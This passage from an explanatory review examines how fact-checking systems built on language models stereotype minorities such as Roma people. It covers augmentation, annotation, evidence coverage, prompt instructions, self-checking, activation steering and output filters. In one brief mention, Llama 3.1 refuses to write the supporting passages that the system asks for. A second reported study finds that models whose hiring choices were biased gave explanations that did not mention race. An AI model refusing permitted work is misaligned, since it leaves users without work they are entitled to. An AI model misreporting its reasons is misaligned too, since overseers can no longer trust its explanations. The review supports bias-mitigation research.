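Suppose a training set has 100 claims about Roma people, of which 80 are worth checking, and 300 about white British people, of which 120 are. Since the rates are 80% and 40%, a classifier could learn to treat the word "Roma" as a sign that a claim is worth checking. If the developer adds a copy of every claim with the group swapped, and the labels all remain correct, each group has 400 claims, of which 200 are worth checking, so the group's name no longer helps to predict the label. Other clues, such as dialect or a mention of caravans, might still help to predict it.

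The fourth step is the hardest. As in counterfactual tests, swapping the group can change whether a claim is true, so the original verdict may no longer be correct unless the developer changes the evidence too. A check-worthiness label is more likely to stay correct, but it doesn't always. A false rumour that Roma children brought measles to a school might lead to attacks on Roma families, while the same rumour about white British children probably wouldn't lead to attacks on their families. Giving both rumours the same label would teach the classifier to ignore this difference in danger.

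*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) builds this check into its data. The dataset labels each of roughly 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic details change what a correct answer requires, under a policy that domain experts helped write. The paper's training method evens out the rewards across pairs where those details shouldn't matter. The models' answers became more consistent without getting worse. The same approach could train a model that expands claims, by rewarding expansions that are equally accurate whichever group the claim names.

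Swapping the groups in existing expansions would be riskier. If an expansion says "Roma parents leave places unclaimed", the model could learn a second prejudice from a copy about Polish parents. Someone would first have to remove the unsupported sentence from the original.

Building word lists also takes local knowledge. Yogarajan and colleagues found that research on reducing bias focuses on men and women and on rich countries such as the United States, and they argue that other countries can't simply "plug in" the results. In New Zealand, for instance, people mix Māori words into English, so a list of American group names would miss many signs that a post is about Māori people.

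### The ClaimHack thesis

The closest test of augmentation in fact-checking is *Benchmarking Claim Detection* (Rayapet Madhusudhan, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Texas at Arlington that studied check-worthiness, not claim expansion. The thesis creates a dataset called ClaimHack by adding transcripts of political debates up to the 2024 American election cycle to ClaimBuster, an existing check-worthiness dataset.

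In a thesis, Rayapet Madhusudhan fine-tuned models from the Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen families to decide whether a sentence was worth checking. The fine-tuning used QLoRA, which needs relatively little compute because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Some training runs used only the ordinary data, and others also included versions of the claims with different demographic terms. Rayapet Madhusudhan measured bias on a separate set of claims based on PolitiFact's work, calculating how much a model's predictions changed when only the demographic terms did.

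The models were sensitive to these terms, and augmentation reduced the bias for most of the protected groups without making the models less accurate. The thesis's abstract gives no figures for either effect.

The result is encouraging, but the test resembles the training. A model trained to ignore swapped group names should do well when tested on them. Its output might still change with a dialect, a surname or a local reference. Debate transcripts are also very different from a mother's post about her child's school. The thesis deals with selecting claims, so a system that adopted its method could select the Eastfield post fairly and then write a stereotyped expansion of it.

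### Side effects on other groups

Training against one bias can make a model worse in other ways. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) fine-tuned three small models on 3,847 multiple-choice questions about gender, training them to prefer the correct answer to each of the wrong ones. They then tested the models on questions about other characteristics, such as race, religion and disability. Half of these questions gave too little information to choose a person, so the right answer was "unknown".

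Overall accuracy improved for every characteristic in all three models. But separating the clear questions from the unclear ones revealed a problem that was worst for physical appearance.

| Model | Unclear questions, before and after | Clear questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

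After training, the models were more likely to name a person when the correct answer was "unknown". Llama also got worse on unclear questions about disability (down 4.0 points) and sexual orientation (down 5.6), although it improved by 11.6 points on race. This matters for claim expansion because short claims often leave out the same sort of information, and a model that answers too readily may fill the gap with a guess about the person.

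The drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping, since a wrong answer can also go against a stereotype. The models may have become more likely to pick someone, which would also explain their gains on the clear questions. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about gender from what they learned about the format of the test. Training another copy on questions unrelated to any social group would have helped separate the two. Some of the published significance figures for Qwen are also wrong, including an impossible p-value above 1.

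Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four ways to reduce bias without full retraining, such as changing the prompt or editing a few of the model's weights. They significantly worsened scores for biases they weren't aimed at in 31.5% of comparisons, and significantly improved the score for the intended bias in only 20.6% of cases. The score combines bias with how sensible the model's choices are, so some of the harm was to general ability. A developer who trains a model on swapped claims about Roma people should therefore also test it on claims about other groups, such as disabled people and Muslims, and report vague claims separately.

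### Who labels the data

Augmentation copies labels, so a mistake in the original label spreads to every augmented version of the example. The annotators' knowledge matters most when a label depends on what a phrase means within a community or whether a sentence about that community is a stereotype.

Members of the group may still disagree. In the study by Deas and colleagues, three native speakers of African American English, all with some background in linguistics, judged whether texts were stereotyped. They agreed no more often than chance (a kappa of −0.021, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed much better on whether a native speaker had written the text (0.619). One Roma annotator could therefore help catch an obvious misunderstanding but couldn't settle for all Roma people whether an expansion is offensive. Using several annotators and keeping their separate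 answers would be better, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

The wording of the question can also help. Stranisci and colleagues asked their annotators whether to remove a sentence, what harm it might do if it stayed, and what harm its removal might do, rather than whether it was toxic. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged. That isn't a reliable error rate, because there were only two annotators, both linguistics students, and the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. But the same questions would suit claim expansions. An annotator could mark "Roma parents leave places unclaimed" as a harmful addition, and the loss of the word "Roma" as harmful too, because the post may be a complaint about discrimination.

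Choosing annotators from more communities doesn't ensure that each community benefits equally. In Neumann and Wolczynski's simulation, choosing equal numbers of annotators from each community helped the minority but helped the majority more.

The claims themselves also need variety. *MultiCW* (2026) offers check-worthiness data balanced across 16 languages, with formal and informal writing on seven topics, but some of its claims are translated from English. Translated claims can help a classifier recognise a factual statement in Polish, but they don't show it which rumours circulate in Poland, let alone among Roma people there. More variety can also shift errors instead of removing them. In *DIA-HARM*, training on dialect raised the detectors' scores but made false flags the bigger problem.

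### Widening the collection of evidence

Even a perfect search cannot find evidence that the collection lacks, so poor coverage of a group limits how many claims about it the system can settle. Suppose the collection contains enough evidence to settle 90% of claims about a majority and 50% of those about a minority, and the search finds this evidence 80% of the time for both. The system can then settle 72% of claims about the majority and 40% of those about the minority. Raising the search's success rate to 90% would increase these figures to 81% and 45%, which widens the gap from 32 percentage points to 36. With the original search, adding enough documents to cover 70% of claims about the minority would narrow the gap to 16 points.

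Stranisci and Hardmeier note that Wikipedia and a database derived from it cover more Westerners than post-colonial people and more men than women. Some fact-checking datasets, such as FEVER, take all their evidence from Wikipedia.

A developer could start by asking fact-checkers to find evidence by hand for a sample of claims about each group. Whatever they find outside the collection shows what is missing. For the Eastfield claim, the missing evidence might be the Roma newspaper's report, the school's admissions record or the minutes of a council meeting. The developer should record the date and origin of each document they add, since a small outlet can be wrong too and last year's admissions policy may be out of date.

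Adding a document doesn't ensure that the system uses it. HerO keeps only ten sentences, so if the expansion has steered the search towards truancy, it may keep none from the newspaper's report. The developer should run the same claims before and after the additions, both with and without expansion. If the report appears only without expansion, the expansion is still keeping it out.

Earlier steps may also need an update. Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) explain that claim detection, the first step, saves work by removing unverifiable claims. A detector trained on a narrow collection might discard the Eastfield post as unverifiable before the system searches the new documents.

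No published experiment seems to have measured how widening a fact-checking collection affects the checking of claims about minorities. The argument for widening one is that a system can't find a document it doesn't have. Widening the collection is also one of the few changes a small fact-checking organisation could make without retraining a model.

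## Reducing the bias when the system runs

Many fact-checking organisations use models they can't retrain, so they need ways to reduce bias while the system runs. Test-time interventions work without retraining, by changing the prompt, the model's internal activity, its output or the steps around the model. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on hiring decisions, grading and multiple-choice questions rather than on claim expansion.

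### Telling the model to ignore the group

The easiest intervention is to add an instruction to the prompt. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell et al., 2023) tested this with Claude 2.0 on 70 decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. Without the instruction, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60.

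One of the best instructions told the model that it was seeing the person's full profile only because of a technical quirk, that using protected characteristics was illegal, and that it should decide as if those characteristics had been removed. This cut the average gap between groups to about 0.15 on a log-odds scale. With a gap of that size, if someone in one group had a 50% chance of a "yes", the chance for someone in another group would differ by about four percentage points. The model's decisions otherwise changed little, and their correlation with the original ones was about 0.92.

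Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, later tested four such instructions in hiring prompts. The instructions worked well in simple prompts, but when the researchers added Meta's name, location and a description of its company culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured interviewing Black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. The written explanations they examined from models that had shown a bias did not mention race or gender. A fact-checking prompt can also contain a lot of extra text, such as retrieved articles, so an instruction that works on a short claim might fail in the full system.

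The effect also varies between models. *RupeeBias* (2026), a test of economic guidance for people in India, added "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to its prompts. This reduced the differences between groups for many models but increased them for GLM 5.1 in English. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models still marked work down for its writing style when the prompt told them not to penalise informal or non-standard English.

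The test most similar to claim expansion is in *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), where models wrote profiles of imaginary users. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes and keep descriptions neutral produced no statistically significant improvement on any measure of bias. It also made the results more variable, so the test could have missed a small improvement.

A stricter approach is to hide the group from the model. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt format of this kind, called "Remove in Context". A fact-checking system could replace "Roma" with a placeholder, have the model write the expansion and then put the word back. But surnames or dialect might still reveal the group, and the expansion would lose useful search terms, such as the name of a Roma newspaper.

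### Having the model check its own text

In self-debiasing, a model looks for bias in its own answer and then answers again. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested this on questions about which person a text refers to. For Llama 70B, a second attempt lowered the bias score from 12.7 to 10.6, and the score fell to 9.0 when the model first explained possible bias. Falcon 40B's score fell only from 32.3 to 29.6 with a second attempt, and its accuracy dropped from 90.8% to 84.5%.

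It may help to tell the model which fault to look for. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a Gemma 4 model judged other models' answers. Its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6% when it criticised its own judgements for one named fault, a bias related to answer length, and then judged again. That bias has nothing to do with social groups, but the result suggests asking a more specific question when checking an expansion. "Does this passage say anything about Roma people that the claim doesn't?" is easier to answer reliably than "Is this passage biased?"

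Self-checking is probably weakest on stereotypes in neutral language, since Liu and Chu found that models often overlook them. Training can improve self-checking. *Self-Debias* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to correct itself, and its errors on 1,000 questions about people fell from 89 to about 26. However, this isn't an option for an organisation that can't fine-tune its model.

The main drawback is the extra computation. HerO writes eight passages for each claim, so reviewing and rewriting all of them would raise the number of model calls at this stage from 8 to 24.

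### Editing the model's internal activity

A model writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for each possible next word. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, changed these probabilities in GPT-2. They trained a classifier to predict gender or religion from the model's internal representation of the text so far, and then removed the information that the classifier relied on. The final probability of each word was

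p = αp̂ + (1 − α)p*

where p* is the model's original probability, p̂ is the probability after the removal, and α sets the strength of the change. One version raised α automatically when the likely next words were strongly associated with a group.

On a test of religious stereotypes, where 50 means no preference for or against them, the best version moved GPT-2's score from 58.0 to 50.0 with almost no loss of fluency. Human raters noticed a much smaller difference, with the average fairness rating rising only from 3.93 to 4.00 out of 5. In one published example, GPT-2 had called a Jewish man a threat to British values, and the altered model called him an ardent gardener who loved fermented soy. The new sentence is less offensive but still made up, and in a hypothetical document it could cause the search to retrieve gardening articles.

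Newer methods often change a model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes text. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a simple version. Researchers subtract the average activations for biased sentences from the average for neutral ones, then add the result, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes. *BiasGym* (2025) contrasts whole paragraphs, which are closer to claim expansions than single sentences are.

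*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with other methods on Mistral 7B. The table gives average accuracy on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The BBQ averages, calculated from the published scores, cover eight characteristics, including race, religion and disability.

| Method | BBQ | MMLU |
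|---|---|---|
| No change | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| Instruction to be fair | 61.1% | 34.4% |
| Model rejects its own biased answers | 55.4% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4% | 27.3% |
| Steering | 65.0% | 46.8% |

Steering gave the largest average improvement and did the least damage to general knowledge. It had an advantage on BBQ because the researchers built the steering vectors from other BBQ questions, though they also used that data for fine-tuning. Steering did worse on religion than both fine-tuning and a simple instruction. The large drop in general knowledge after one sentence about fairness is surprising, and a newer or larger model might not react that way.

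#### Moving a model to a neutral midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used a more precise method called affine concept editing. For race, it works as follows at each layer of the model:

1. Run the model on texts about Black people and similar texts about white people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Find the direction, u, that runs from one average to the other, after adjusting for how much each activation normally varies.
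3. Measure how far each average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. While the model runs, move every new set of activations, v, to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of the activations along the race direction. Suppose the two averages lie at 2 and 6, so the midpoint is 4. If the activations for a job application lie at 5.5, the formula subtracts 1.5 along u and leaves everything else unchanged.

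With this method, the gaps in interview rates stayed below 2.5 percentage points in every test and were usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of a college's alumni network. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so an organisation could use it with Llama 3.1, which HerO runs on, but not with a model available only through a company's online service.

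Claim expansion is a harder case than hiring because a system can't check the Eastfield claim without knowing that the families were Roma, whereas an employer shouldn't consider an applicant's race at all. *GGSS* (2026), which tested steering on models that process images and text, warns that strong steering can turn from debiasing into "attribute removal". In a claim expansion, this could remove the word "Roma" and with it the point of the complaint. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, so a developer would also have to find and test a new direction for Roma people.

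### Catching stereotypes in the output

Another option is to let the model write freely and check the result with a second program. *BiasAlert* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares new text with a database of known stereotypes, drawn from the posts that Sap and colleagues collected for *Social Bias Frames*. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2 then labels the text as biased or unbiased and identifies the target of any bias. *BiasAlert* classified 84% of a set of Reddit comments correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-4. On a second dataset, it scored 70%, below the 76% of OpenAI's moderation tool.

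Fan and colleagues also used the detector to stop models in the middle of a biased answer. For the worst of eight models, the share of biased answers fell from 28.3% to 4.2%, but the test used only 40 prompts. Each check took about 1.4 seconds, so checking eight passages one at a time would take around 11 seconds.

The researchers acknowledge that the database is out of date and that the search has trouble matching subtle bias to the right entry. It might miss the sentence about Roma parents leaving places unclaimed, for example. Blocking a passage also leaves a gap in the search query. A better system would request a replacement or use the original claim.

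A newer kind of detector gives feedback that the model can use to revise its answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested one called RBD-8B, which was trained to find bias in a model's judgements. Self-criticism gave the highest accuracy in most combinations of model and bias, so a separate detector isn't necessarily better than asking the original model a well-worded question.

### Changing the steps around the model

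A developer can also assume that some expansions will contain stereotypes and try to limit the harm they cause. The experiments described earlier test parts of this approach, but not its effect on social bias in claim expansion.

#### Searching with the original claim

The tests by Goyal and colleagues support keeping the original claim in the query. HerO does this but gives the claim little weight. A stronger safeguard would be to run a second search with the claim alone and reserve, say, four of the ten evidence slots for its results. This would add one search, but the model would not have to generate any more text.

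#### Pooling several points of view

The system could also write separate supporting, refuting and neutral passages, search with each set and pool the results. Bakke and Heggelund tested similar sets one at a time, so their scores don't show how well a pool would work. Suppose that the three searches have a 30%, 10% and 20% chance of finding the one useful document. If the searches were independent, the chance that at least one would find it is

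1 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 50%

The true figure would probably be lower because the same model writes all the passages. Pooling balances the passages' stance but not necessarily their subject. For example, the passage "Roma parents often leave places unclaimed, but these families applied" supports the Eastfield claim but still contains the stereotype. The system would also have to reserve places for each set, since Llama 3.1 sometimes refuses to write the supporting passages.

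#### Checking every added statement

An entailment check would test whether each added sentence must be true if the claim is true. A system could delete any sentence that fails, unless a source supports it. Yoon and colleagues used a model for a similar sentence-by-sentence comparison in their leakage test, so the procedure is practical. However, they used it to find signs of memorised evidence, not to remove stereotypes.

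Strict use of this rule would delete most of a hypothetical document, including the guesses that make it useful for searching. The rule therefore suits inferred intents and background facts, which go directly to the verdict step. For search queries, a developer could limit the rule to sentences that describe a social group or explain its members' behaviour.

The source also has to be about the right event, since a genuine report on vaccination rates elsewhere wouldn't show what happened in Eastfield.

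#### Sending cases to people

Nair's system was designed to send disputed posts to a human. Systems usually choose such cases by low confidence, but most false flags in *DIA-HARM* came with very high confidence. It may be better to have the system judge each claim with and without the expansion, and ask a person to decide when the verdicts differ. If that happened for 5% of 10,000 claims, people would have 500 to review.

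Reviewers should see the expansion and both sets of evidence, because the final explanation may not reveal the problem. They would still miss cases where both verdicts were wrong in the same way.

### One claim with and without safeguards

The invented example below follows the Eastfield claim through a system like HerO, first without safeguards and then with two. The first safeguard is an entailment check on sentences about social groups, and the second is to reserve places for results from a search with the original claim.

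| Step | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | "The families applied for places. Schools often report that Roma parents leave places unclaimed." | The check keeps the first sentence and deletes the second |
| Search | One search with the claim and the whole expansion | One search with the claim and the remaining sentence, and another with the claim alone |
| Evidence | Ten sentences, mostly about truancy and unused school places | Six sentences about school admissions and four from the claim-only search, including a Roma newspaper's report of the refusals |
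| Verdict | Refuted | Supported |

Either safeguard alone might have been enough. If the check had missed the stereotype, the claim-only search could still have found the newspaper's report. A developer would have to test the safeguards separately on many claims to learn how much each contributes.

If the newspaper's report weren't in the collection, the best result that the safeguards could achieve might be "not enough evidence".

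### When the group matters

Ignoring a person's group can prevent stereotyping, but it can also lead to mistakes when groups differ. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) defines one form of fairness as a model's output staying roughly the same when only the demographic information changes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this is often the wrong goal. If a shop bans headwear at work, for example, American law may require it to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring such differences.

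They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which required the model to distinguish between two groups. Some were factual, such as which group was overrepresented in an occupation. Others asked for value judgements, such as whether one group should receive extra help to enter a profession. The researchers used two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that require a distinction

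contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

The first falls when a model ignores real differences, and the second falls when it invents differences or applies them where they don't belong.

Wang and colleagues then added four debiasing prompts to three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, including on factual questions. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might now say that neither men nor women were. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

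#### A reply and its limits

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) suggests that models often recognise these differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. The paper proposes a two-stage prompt in which the model first decides whether group membership is relevant, then answers the question. In tests of ten models on four sets of value questions, this prompt gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

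That measure doesn't penalise a model for reporting a difference in every case. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on questions about affirmative action. The second column of figures is calculated from the other two.

| Prompt | Group should matter | Group shouldn't matter | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 76.8% | 44.0% | 60.4% |
| Self-debiasing, average of three prompts | 24.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
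| Two-stage prompt | 89.7% | 14.0% | 51.9% |

In the first stage, the model classified the group as relevant in 96.7% of cases, although it was relevant in only half. The model had already distinguished between the groups too often with the plain question. The two-stage prompt strengthened that tendency, and overall accuracy fell. When the researchers supplied the correct answer to the first stage, accuracy rose to 85.9%, so the model could use the distinction even though it couldn't reliably make it. On two of the other question sets, supplying the correct answer made little difference.

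The answers counted as correct here also depend on the benchmark's values, and an opponent of affirmative action would reject many of them. Zhang and colleagues left out the factual questions, which are the closest to fact-checking, because a wrong answer might reflect a lack of knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that retrieving evidence could help with such questions, but didn't test this.

#### Keeping the group but not the guess

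Fact-checking has an advantage over these benchmarks because the claim itself usually shows whether the group matters. An invented example is "Roma pupils in this county are twice as likely as other pupils to be excluded from school." A model told to ignore ethnicity might write about exclusions in general. The search would then find the county's overall rate, which can't settle the claim. The system needs to keep "Roma" in the query and look for exclusion figures by ethnicity.

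The system doesn't need a theory about why the rates differ. "Roma parents don't value education" would be an unsupported guess even if the figures proved the claim true. An entailment check could remove that sentence and keep the comparison between groups, whereas a general instruction to ignore ethnicity might lose both. The same check would work for the Eastfield post, where the system has to know that the families were Roma but has no reason to guess what Roma parents usually do.
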